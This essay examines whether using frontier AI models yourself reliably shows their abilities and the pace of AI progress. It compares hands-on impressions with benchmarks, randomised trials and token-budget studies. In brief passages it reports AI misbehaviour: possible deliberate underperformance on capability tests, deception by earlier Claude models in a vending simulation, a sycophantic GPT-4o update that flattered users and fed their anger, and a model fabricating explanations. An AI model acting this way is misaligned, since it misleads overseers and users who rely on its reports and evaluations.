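# Using frontier AI models yourself as a basis for views on AI progress

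## The advice to use the models yourself, and the reasons for it

Many people who write about AI advise anyone who wants an opinion on it to use frontier models themselves, and to use them a lot. Frontier models are the most capable ones available at a given time, such as those in ChatGPT or Claude. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies AI at work, gives this advice to managers and office workers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of major model releases, gives it to people choosing between top models. The pseudonymous writer janus came to a similar view in 2020, after spending hundreds of hours with OpenAI's GPT-3 while trying to work out what sort of thing a language model is.

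Someone who follows this advice may want to know what a model can do, how fast AI is advancing, or what a model's character is like. An afternoon with a chatbot could teach them a good deal about its abilities but almost nothing about the speed of progress.

The obvious alternative to using the models yourself is reading their benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. Once the best models all score near the top, the benchmark no longer separates them, which is called saturation. Contamination, which is harder to spot, inflates a model's score when a benchmark's questions or answers end up in its training data. Mollick writes in *Giving your AI a Job Interview* (2025) that many tests also contain errors, so a perfect score may be out of reach, and that often nobody knows whether going from 84% to 85% is as hard as going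 from 40% to 41%. It can also be unclear what a right answer shows. Mollick says he has "no idea" what a model's correct answers tell us on questions like two from the popular benchmark MMLU-Pro, one about the cranial capacity of *Homo erectus* and the other about a 1979 live album by Cheap Trick.

He still thinks that benchmarks, taken together, track some underlying ability. His main objection is that the few robust ones test maths, science, reasoning and coding, so someone who cares about writing, business advice or empathy has very little evidence to use.

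### Ten hours, and a jagged frontier

Mollick's best-known rule is that it takes about ten hours to see what a model does well and badly. In March 2024, he estimated that under 5% of the people in the groups he spoke to had put in "the required 10 hours", a remark the programmer Simon Willison saved on his blog. "Required" is a bit too strong, since Mollick called the figure "my loose rule of thumb" in comments that Stanford GSB (2024) published. He explained that people give up early because the first answers are bad or the experience unsettles them.

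Mollick, in *Getting started with AI* (2024), illustrates the problem with a study in which doctors who had GPT-4 diagnosed no better than doctors who didn't, and both groups did worse than ChatGPT alone. Some doctors overruled the AI when it was right. Many typed in narrow questions, as they would with a search engine, and only a fraction realised that they could paste in the whole case history and ask for a full answer. Mollick recommends spending ten hours using AI on tasks that matter to the user, starting in the user's own field, because an expert can quickly tell a wrong answer from a right one.

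The advice has changed with the products. Mollick (2026), in *An opinionated guide to which AI to use to do stuff*, tells readers to pay for Claude or ChatGPT and give an agent (a model with tools that let it act on a computer) a real task from their own life. He gave one the full PDF of his forthcoming book, which had already been professionally proofread. The agent worked for 30 minutes, tracked down 195 references and returned pages of notes, all accurate and many absurdly picky. He probably couldn't have learned about the pickiness from a test score.

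Mollick's reason for all this practice is the jagged frontier, a term he and his co-authors coined for the uneven boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks that seem similarly difficult but that it fails. A human colleague who can do something hard can usually do the easier version too, but this can't be assumed of AI. In *The Shape of AI* (2025), Mollick describes AI as superhuman at medical diagnosis but unable to do simple visual puzzles or run a vending machine. Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, describes an AI that ran a small shop for staff at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It invented a payment address, sold metal objects at a loss and told a customer that it would be waiting by the store in a navy blazer. If human difficulty doesn't predict where a model fails, then knowing how "smart" it is in general won't settle whether it can do a particular job, and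 somebody has to test it on that job.

The evidence for jaggedness comes from an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises. The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to prompt it. On product-innovation tasks, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked roughly 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. On a brand-strategy case where the key clue was in interview notes rather than the spreadsheet, consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those with GPT-4 and the overview.

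This is much better evidence for the jagged frontier than for the ten hours of practice. The consultants were professionals doing work close to their daily jobs, which is where Mollick says to begin, and many still got a wrong answer by relying on the model. The experiment did not vary how much practice people had, so it can't show whether ten hours would have helped.

### From a list of failures to a job interview

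In *Gradually, then Suddenly* (2024), Mollick also addressed what to do when a new model comes out, which an hour count does not cover. He proposed keeping an "impossibility list" of tasks that a person's own experiments show AI cannot do but almost can, and retrying them at every update. One of his entries at the time was writing a satisfying mystery for the reader to solve. Earlier that year, he had seen GPT-4 garble a table of camera sales in an old PDF. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet later turned it into a nearly flawless graph, and he decided to hand such work to AI from then on.

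Mollick thinks that thresholds of this kind matter more than steady gains, and that benchmarks can miss them. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o scored about the same on many tests, but when he gave the leading models a passage from *Hamlet* that hints at an obscene name for a flower, only Claude identified the hint. The example illustrates his point, but one question about one passage is weak evidence for a threshold of "understanding".

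An impossibility list is a small private benchmark. Every item starts as a task the models fail, so the list isn't saturated at first, and nobody has published the answers. Both advantages fade. Mollick's own standing test, a picture of an otter using wifi on a plane, became too easy for the models, and so well known that by December 2025 he was telling an image model to search the web for it. Even when it is new, the list records only improvement, so it won't show whether a new model has become worse at something the old one did well.

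For organisations, Mollick recommends a stricter test, which he calls a job interview. The organisation takes realistic tasks from its own work, runs each one several times on several models, has experts judge the results, and repeats the process when new models arrive. He bases this on GDPval, a test by OpenAI. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote projects that would take a person four to seven hours. Both models and paid professionals did the projects, and other experts spent over an hour grading each question without knowing whose work was whose. The best models did better than the humans at software development and personal financial advice, but worse than pharmacists, industrial engineers and estate agents.

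The repeated runs matter because a single run can't show whether a model's rating reflects a stable tendency or chance. In a simpler test, Mollick pitched several models a company that delivers guacamole by drone and asked each one ten times to rate the idea from 1 to 10. He would have given it a 2 at most, and all the models rated it higher. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but they differed widely between models. Grok rated it a great idea, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 gave it lower scores.

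This advice goes well beyond forming a hands-on impression, which is a judgement of a model that someone makes by using it, without a fixed scoring rule. Users often call such impressions "vibes". Mollick says that vibes can be enough for an individual's daily work but that organisations can't rely on them.

### How Mowshowitz reviews a model

Mowshowitz's wording is more absolute in *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* (March 2026), but he was writing only about how to tell GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apart. To do that, he wrote, "you have to use the models, talk to the models", get reports from others who have, and form an overall picture. He still thinks benchmarks give a good general sense of the landscape.

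Mowshowitz also does much more than talk to the model. He begins with the company's pitch, then collects benchmark results from as many testers as he can find. The results for GPT-5.4 conflicted, with one firm ranking it first and another placing it below Gemini 3.1 Pro and a mid-sized Claude. He then reads the system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety and capability tests. On OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, GPT-5.4 looked, if anything, slightly weaker than GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model before it, which was odd because users were calling GPT-5.4 a big step up. He considered several explanations. OpenAI might have tuned the model for common tasks, the model might have been underperforming on purpose, or OpenAI might simply have put the older coding model's abilities into a general chatbot.

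He adds his own experience with the models, which for GPT-5.4 included no coding. He sorts dozens of user reactions from glowing to unimpressed, so that readers can see how many fall where, and he polls his followers on whether they are switching. He warns that these followers are "presumably biased towards Anthropic in various ways", but the poll is still useful because the likely direction of the bias is known. When 40% of the respondents who chose GPT for coding said that the new release had made them switch, the result counted for more because the followers polled probably favoured Anthropic. He ends by combining all this evidence into one judgement, but still tells readers to try both leading models on their own questions.

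Mowshowitz's review of Claude Opus 4.8, from early summer 2026, shows how he weighs different kinds of evidence. Anthropic emphasized the model's honesty and a rise from 64.3% to 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test. He dismissed GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, as saturated and basically noise. The 2026 US mathematical olympiad was more informative. Anthropic was confident that its problems had not leaked into training, and the score rose from 69.3% for Opus 4.7 to 96.7% for Opus 4.8. Most of the other gains were small. Across dozens of tests, the new model scored about midway between Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's stronger Mythos, and he learned more from that consistency than from any single score.

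But Opus 4.8 did worse than both GPT-5.5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on Vending-Bench, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending-machine business. It left the machine empty, set prices too high and fell for scam suppliers thirty times as often as Opus 4.7 had. In one run it sent over $9,000 to a fake membership scheme. It did not, however, use the deception that had helped some earlier Claude models win. The verdict's main qualification, a warning about negotiation and other adversarial work, came from this outside test, and few users would have found the problem by chatting with the model.

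Users disagreed most about honesty, which Anthropic was advertising. A lawyer saw fewer invented facts, but a programmer found that the model had given a function's running time as 120 milliseconds when it was 2.4. Another user thought he was seeing more fabrications than before, then wondered whether he only noticed them because the model now flagged them. Complaints about harshness were also mixed, perhaps partly because people reporting on "Opus 4.8" were using it with different settings. One user encountered the harshness in private mode but not when the model could draw on his earlier chats.

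Mowshowitz warns that people "draw global conclusions from local data" in such reports. He hadn't encountered the harshness himself, and he relied on other people's accounts for coding. He concluded that honesty had improved, though not hugely, and that Opus 4.8 was the best model then available.

That seems a sensible reading of the evidence, but Mowshowitz doesn't state how he weights it, and another careful reader could reach a different conclusion. The procedure is also partly circular. He discounts people who call the model terrible because he thinks that is "obviously not true", so he needs a fair idea of how good the model is before the reactions can help. He also relies very heavily on tests and on other people, although he says there is no substitute for using the models.

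### janus against question-and-answer tests

janus's objection to static tests is older, and it belongs to a kind of model that most people never use now. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a base model: its training had taught it only to predict how a text continues. Given a question, it produced a likely continuation, which need not be the best answer it could give. Scott Alexander retells one of janus's examples in Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* (2023). A user asked a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one.

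The preface to *Simulacra and Simulators*, a printed collection of janus's essays, criticizes OpenAI's papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3 for emphasizing closed questions, such as sorting a list or completing an analogy. janus thought this habit came from older systems that researchers had trained to map each question to an answer. When janus wrote prompts that looked like a demonstration of Python's sorting function, GPT-3 sorted lists better than OpenAI had reported, so the published score depended on the prompt as well as the model.

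janus credits the insight to sheer time spent. Janus, in *Simulators* (2022), says that the essay's central term came out of "Hours of GPT gameplay" and not from any deliberate search for a word. But the same essay contains a less flattering story about hands-on experience. Years earlier janus had played with much weaker text generators, found them magical, and never asked what would happen if they kept improving.

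Later training removed much of the original problem. Developers began rewarding models for behaving as a stable, helpful assistant, so they now usually make a real attempt to answer a plain question. According to the preface, this overturned some of janus's framework, but the point that a score depends on both the model and how it is run still holds. For example, many models have an effort level, a setting that controls how much computation the model uses for an answer. On a coding test by the media company Every, Opus 4.8 scored 63 out of 100 at one effort level and 42 at the level below.

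janus still gives verdicts from direct contact, these days mostly on models' personalities. In March 2026 Mowshowitz quoted one: GPT-5.4 was "so far a huge positive update re OpenAI". It came with no test and no stated criterion, so a reader can only decide how far to trust janus.

### What release benchmarks still do

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues against relying on the scores that companies publish at launch. In *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026), he says that he barely looked at the evaluation results for either model. He argues that from about 2023 to 2025, developers were adding basic abilities such as tool use and extended reasoning, and users could notice in chat that a higher-scoring model was better. Now the top models are close, and the differences that matter to him show up in long agent tasks. He could tell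 Claude to "clean up this branch and push the PR" and trust it to understand the context, while Codex needed more detailed instructions and sometimes skipped files or put things in odd places.

Lambert's main example is Gemini 3 Pro, which observers hailed in November 2025 as Google's return to the lead. Within about two months, he says, Google had effectively no impact at the frontier of coding agents. This is weaker evidence against benchmarks than he suggests, because he describes a "collective vibe" that Google was back, so people's impressions were wrong along with whatever scores contributed to them. He also admits that he had doubted Anthropic's bet on coding in May 2025, partly because results like mathematics-olympiad gold medals distracted him. His remedy, to use several models all the time and test them consistently, restores some of the discipline of a benchmark.

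Fixed tasks allow checks that people can't easily make through their own use, such as repeating a task with one setting changed. After Opus 4.8 did badly on Vending-Bench, Andon Labs ran the same simulation again with the effort level lowered from "max" to "high". The model did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7, which suggests that the setting explained part of the drop. Andon Labs guesses that longer reasoning fills the model's working memory sooner, so the model has to compress its notes and forgets more.

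Comparing models over time is even harder, because people's memories of how GPT-4 felt in 2023 don't reliably show what it could do. Mollick partly addresses this by reusing old ideas. He had GPT-5 build a game for designing brutalist buildings, and less than a year later he gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same task. The results were starkly different, but the newer model was working inside Codex, OpenAI's agent software, so the comparison reflects the software as well as the model.

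## How accurately users judge what a model can do

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's staff tried an upcoming update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and noticed a problem that the company's tests had missed. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update generally did well on the company's evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. But some expert testers, who spend a lot of time with each new model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway. The update turned out to be strongly sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy. It encouraged impulsive decisions and fed people's anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release.

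None of OpenAI's release checks measured sycophancy. The company had also begun using users' thumbs-up ratings as a reward in training, which can favour agreeable answers. It now says it should have paid more attention to the testers, and it has promised to block launches on evidence like theirs even when the metrics look good.

That seems right, but the episode gives less support to hands-on impressions in general. As Lambert put it in Interconnects, "Relying on qualitative judgments feels risky!" The testers were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The early users who liked the update were also judging it by using it. And OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine, so it's hard to know how far to trust their unease.

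*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) provides cleaner evidence that use teaches people something. The researchers paid freelancers to identify the AI-written articles in a set of 300 English non-fiction articles. Half came from newspapers and magazines, and AI models wrote the other half to the same headlines. Five of the readers often used such models for writing or editing. They got no training or feedback, but their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, even though the researchers had disguised some of the AI text by paraphrasing or "humanising" it. Four other readers, who never used AI for writing, judged only the first 60 articles. They identified 57% of the AI articles but also labelled about half of the human ones as AI, so they were close to guessing. They still rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, compared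 with 4.4 for the experienced readers.

Five people is a small group, and some of their skill may have come from editing and copywriting rather than from using ChatGPT. The majority vote also hides one reader's failure to detect articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. That reader caught 87% of the ordinary GPT-4o articles but only 17% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the disguised ones, because they relied too much on informal writing as a sign of a human author. The other four coped well with the new model.

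These readers had learned how AI text sounds. They might have had no idea how often the same models get a job right, which people find out largely by counting correct results.

### How many tries it takes

Suppose one model succeeds on 60% of the tasks a user cares about and another on 70%, and that each result is independent of the others. The user tries each model on ten tasks. The worse model will score higher about 24% of the time and tie another 17%, so about four times in ten the user won't see that the better model is better.

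A reliable comparison takes about 350 tasks per model. "Reliable" here follows the usual convention: an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of tasks is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 353

The first bracket comes from the two error rates, the second measures how much the results vary by chance, and the 0.1 is the gap between the models. Because the gap is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. Detecting a gap of 30 points, such as 50% against 80%, takes fewer than 40 tasks per model. Real tasks are also rarely independent, so a user may learn little more from ten bugs in the same program than from two or three.

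A big jump is much easier to see. If the old model always failed a task and the new one succeeds 80% of the time, five tries will almost certainly include one success, and 94% of the time they will include at least three. This is why Mollick's impossibility list can work with so few attempts. However, five failures don't prove that the old model never succeeds. A model that succeeds 40% of the time will still fail five times in a row in about 8% of cases, so it's worth trying a task several times before calling it impossible.

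Personal use is a good way to detect large changes but a bad way to rank models that are close in ability or to rule out rare errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works through an example in which checking a model's drafts stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of them contain an error. To be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, a user would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

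The same noise shows up with current coding models. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu tested "caveman mode", a popular trick that makes a model write very tersely and supposedly saves money. After two runs on a code-optimisation task, the average cost was $12.45 with the trick and $40.38 without it. After 50 runs, the averages were $17.97 and $24.21. The trick saved money on this task, but far less than the first two runs suggested, and it probably made the results worse on two other tasks.

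On the same optimisation task, the gap between the best and worst GPT setups was smaller than the typical variation between runs of one setup. Luu thinks this helps explain the contradictory claims people made when GPT-5.5 came out, such as that it was cheaper than GPT-5.4 and that it was much more expensive. Results from just three small benchmarks could support every one of these claims. Max Bittker, who runs a startup that builds training environments for AI, told Luu that people easily go from calling a new model amazing to saying "Oops, I was still using the old model the whole time".

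Published benchmarks have this problem too. DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, has about 100 pass-or-fail tasks, and the best models nearly always pass most of the easy ones and fail most of the hard ones. The ranking therefore depends on the few tasks in between, and Luu says that swapping just one could reverse the order of the top two models.

### What happened when researchers checked users' beliefs

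In these examples, the user at least knows whether each attempt succeeded. People often want to know something harder to judge, such as whether AI is saving them time.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared programmers' estimates of how much AI sped them up with its measured effect in a randomised trial. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, recruited 16 programmers to work on open-source projects they had known for five years on average. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. When allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%,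 but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%.

Inexperience doesn't explain this very well. The programmers typically had tens to hundreds of hours of practice with language models, well over Mollick's ten, though fewer than half had used Cursor. They also recorded their own times, so they had a fair idea of how long each task had taken. But they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken with AI instead of without it, or the reverse, and nobody can see that in ordinary use.

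The programmers' mistake is clearer than the exact size of the slowdown. METR's confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% slower, and when Lijo re-analysed the data, he got a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on which average he used. The programmers did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so the data can't show how often AI helped. Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

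That trial used early-2025 tools. METR (2026) began another in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI and the 47 new ones about 4% faster, but both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown. METR calls the data unreliable and thinks the true gains are probably larger, because the people keenest on AI no longer wanted to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers also said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR thinks AI probably speeds these programmers up more than it did in early 2025, but the experiment gives only very weak evidence of how much.

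None of this makes people's own estimates more trustworthy. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they knew about the trial. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. Some of the threefold speedups may well be real, since the tools have improved so much, but feeling faster is weak evidence of a speedup.

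Users can also misjudge a single answer. In the 2023 consultant experiment, which Mollick co-authored, people using GPT-4 on a brand-strategy case were right less often than people without it. The researchers had chosen the case in advance because the model handled it badly, although it looked like ordinary consulting work. Lijo notes that the consultants with GPT-4 also finished sooner, as one would expect if they trusted it too much. He also suggests another explanation: they may not have thought a low-stakes exercise was worth checking carefully. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

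In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people form a general opinion of a model from a few of its answers. They collected 19,000 examples of people who saw what a model got right or wrong and then judged where else it might succeed, across 79 tasks from two benchmarks. People generalised in consistent ways that software could predict, but the models' successes and failures didn't follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them.

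Both studies tested models that are now outdated, so they aren't a sound basis for predicting what a model can do in late 2026. But the mismatch that Vafa and his co-authors measured may persist with models newer than GPT-4. Better models don't automatically fix it, because people also trust them with harder tasks.

### When good style passes for ability

People react to how a model writes as well as to what it gets right. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Thane Ruthenis guesses that people loved one update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly for its appealing personality. Ruthenis had a similar experience with Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes long reports. Some of its summaries seemed dense and intelligent at first, but it "turned out most of it was just AI slop underneath anyway", and the effect disappeared once Ruthenis had learned to recognise the slop. This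 is only one person's account, but in it continued use corrected a first impression that someone who stopped after a week might have kept.

In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, Sean Goedecke is "fairly agnostic" about whether people can judge ability by feel. He thinks it may be possible, but that it would be very easy to fool yourself. He also thinks a model's way of talking can lead people to underrate it. He would struggle to think of a model that talked like GPT-4o as very smart, even though it could be. The mood when GPT-5 came out was very negative, but three months later a version of it was his favourite model for coding agents.

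Votes on Chatbot Arena show the influence of style on a larger scale. Visitors to the site put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer, and the site ranks models by these votes. *So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026) uses Arena data to compare Meta's Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Llama's answers were funnier, used more formatting, gave more examples and said much less about ethics, and all of these traits were associated with winning votes. Humour and expressive emotion were associated with winning on writing tasks but with losing on science and technical ones, where logical rigour mattered more.

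These correlations don't prove that the jokes caused people to vote as they did. A voter who wants a funny poem is also right to reward humour. But it is a mistake to read the result as a ranking of how capable the models are.

### Making hands-on judgements more reliable

Goedecke tests a model by giving it a problem he is already working on, while he continues to work on it himself. If the model fails, he has lost little time, and if it succeeds, he gets a second opinion that he understands well enough to judge. Returning to the same demanding work with each new model also makes its writing style matter less, because broken code fails however pleasant the prose around it is. But this method is slow, which is why he says it takes months to know whether a model is good.

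Models can also rank differently on real work than on a short test of the same skill. In Luu's small benchmark, models wrote a program to play a board game, and Claude Opus did substantially better than GPT. When Luu supervised the models through the much longer job of building a very strong player, GPT seemed to do better, because Opus kept making up explanations. Other heavy users, including some who preferred Claude, told Luu the same about Opus. Yet Opus scores far better than GPT on two published benchmarks of not making things up or spotting false information. Luu suspects that they measure something different from what happens during debugging, but isn't sure.

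An organisation can judge a model's abilities more systematically than an individual user. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Giving both models the same tasks can also reduce the number needed. If the 60% and 70% models from earlier get different results on only a fifth of the tasks, about 150 shared tasks are enough, instead of 350 for each model. Hiding the models' names also helps, because it stops the user from favouring a brand or expecting the newest release to be best. It doesn't remove the influence of style, which sways Arena's voters even though they don't see the names either.

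Neither precaution will make all users agree, and sometimes users should disagree. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 mostly technical AI users, 86% of whom had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its scores suggested. The researchers then rewrote coding problems to suit several imagined users and had language models judge the answers from each user's point of view. For the imagined beginner, GPT-5.1 won 3% of its comparisons with a smaller OpenAI model on the original problems but 77% on the personalised ones. Rewriting the problems without personalising them barely changed the result. Real beginners might choose differently from the language models that stood in for them. Still, two people comparing the same pair of models could easily reach opposite verdicts and both be right about their own work.

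Random assignment is the best way to answer the question that METR's programmers got wrong, because it supplies the comparison that a single user never sees. In the pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and asked them all to speed up the same model-training script. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. Fixing the task also stops people from holding back jobs they don't want to do without AI, but results from one script can't show how much Fable 5 helps with other work.

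Impressions of style can be measured too. Dunlap's method, VibeCheck, identifies traits on which two models' answers differ, such as friendliness or formality. A panel of language models then scores each pair of answers 1 or −1 depending on which is friendlier, for example, or 0 for a tie. Over many pairs, the scores show whether the models differ on that trait, and comparing the scores with people's votes shows whether the trait predicts which answers they prefer. On a set of maths problems, GPT-4o used more mathematical typesetting than Llama 3 405B, and people tended to prefer answers with more of it. Llama's answers were overly detailed, and answers with that trait tended to lose. Someone who felt that GPT-4o was better at maths could use VibeCheck to find out whether they were mostly responding to the layout, but they would still have to check whether the answers were correct.

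## Judging the pace of AI progress from personal use

*We're living in an AI twilight zone*, an Axios column by VandeHei and Allen (2026), called AI "simultaneously underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". Both could be true, because daily use shows what today's models can do, while the trajectory is how fast they are changing. Judging that speed requires comparing models at different times under similar conditions, which ordinary use rarely allows. Over a year, a user typically gets a new model in new software, learns to write better prompts and starts giving it harder work, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the model.

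METR tries to make comparable observations by measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In early 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and it had been doubling roughly every seven months. By the end of that year the best agents had horizons of two and a half to five hours.

A steady doubling of models' time horizons looks very different to people who do different work. If we make the simplifying assumption that a model is equally likely to go wrong at every point in a task, its chance of finishing a task that takes a person T hours is 0.5^(T/H), where H is its time horizon.

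| Time horizon | Success on a 15-minute task | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 0.4% |
| 2 hours | 92% | 6% |
| 4 hours | 96% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 98% | 50% |

Someone with 15-minute tasks would struggle to notice any of these improvements after the first, while someone with eight-hour tasks would see almost nothing but failure until a model was suddenly worth using. Real tasks don't fail this neatly, but two careful people could still watch the same trend and disagree, with one reporting that progress had leveled off and the other that it had jumped.

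### Free versions and small budgets

In a widely shared essay from early 2026, Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company HyperWrite, compared judging AI by free ChatGPT to judging smartphones by a flip phone. He said the free version was over a year behind what paying users had. Fast Company's *In defense of not paying for AI* (2026), by Jared Newman, calls that claim "provably false" and argues that people can learn a lot about the state of AI without paying.

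That dispute is mostly about which models free users can open. How much work the model does on each request also matters, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured its effect. For AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), researchers gave models hacking tasks and varied the number of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best recent models could handle tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million, they could handle tasks of about 14 hours. (AISI requires an 80% success rate here, so these figures aren't comparable with METR's.)

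The token budget also changed the apparent speed of progress. Over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with the smaller one. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the large budget and 67 to 91 days at the small one.

Small token budgets hide progress because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's work. A tight limit therefore rules out the longest tasks first. No model finished The Last Ones, an AISI simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. This problem is fairly new, as AISI found in earlier work on hacking tasks that extra tokens rarely helped before November 2025 because models got stuck and couldn't recover.

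The blog post *Get You a Model* applies these results to subscriptions and says that people on free, low-effort versions capture "maybe a tenth of the improvement". That looks too pessimistic even on the post's own numbers. In August 2025 the best models could do 8-minute tasks on the small budget and 13-minute tasks on the large one. By AISI's latest figures, the length of tasks they could do had grown about 17-fold on the small budget and 65-fold on the large one, so someone on the small budget would have seen four of the six doublings. AISI didn't test subscription plans, and both of its budgets are far larger than a chat answer, which the post puts at about 1,200 tokens.

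How much a user misses also depends on the subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's post, reports tests of six models on five benchmarks outside hacking. Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, although the researchers used only 12 of the problems and the gain varied a lot between models. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points. Newman's advice may therefore suit someone who mostly asks about symptoms and medication, but it is much less suited to someone who wants to know how fast AI is improving at maths.

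### When the model can already do everything you ask

Paying for a better model doesn't help users judge progress if they have nothing hard to ask it. By mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so someone who used AI for household sums, or even for most university coursework, could see little further improvement.

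*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a LessWrong post, ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Within six months, 32 of the top 100 were solved in a wave of results driven by AI systems or by people with heavy help from them. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

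Experts can judge models on harder problems than other users can, but their judgements can go out of date just as fast. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who follows AI closely, said on a podcast by the research group Epoch AI in January 2026 that models had "not really succeeded in solving problems where creativity is required". The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge quotes him as placing them at about the level of a contest problem, and says this view was obsolete by May. Litt may well have been right about the models he had in January, but testing them more carefully wouldn't have told him how long his judgement would hold.

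Progress is also uneven enough that users can honestly disagree about its direction. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. In a May 2026 Hacker News discussion titled *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, one commenter said that anybody in computer security had seen a "big inflection point" that spring. Another had been trying to make a game with GPT-5.5, which kept struggling, and wondered how much of the inflection point was marketing.

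### How impressions from 2025 and 2026 held up

Impressions of AI progress are useful when they are dated, because later results can prove them wrong. In March 2025, a founder of a startup that uses AI to find security flaws in software reported that new models had barely helped since the previous August. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had made a large difference in 2024, but later releases, including OpenAI's reasoning models, had barely improved the company's internal test results or its developers' ability to find bugs, even as public benchmark scores rose. Other founders had described the same experience. The founder concluded that the reported gains didn't reflect general or economically useful ability, and suspected that AI companies were partly cheating on the benchmarks.

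This was much better evidence than a few chats, since the company had its own tests and tried nearly every major release on the same job. But understanding a large program well enough to find its weak points takes an expert far more than an hour, which was about the longest time horizon METR had measured then. Models could therefore get much better at shorter work without becoming noticeably more useful to this company. The founder was probably right about the product but wrong to generalise from it. Around a year later, someone replied under the post that the situation was completely different and that the newest Codex models were finding remarkable flaws.

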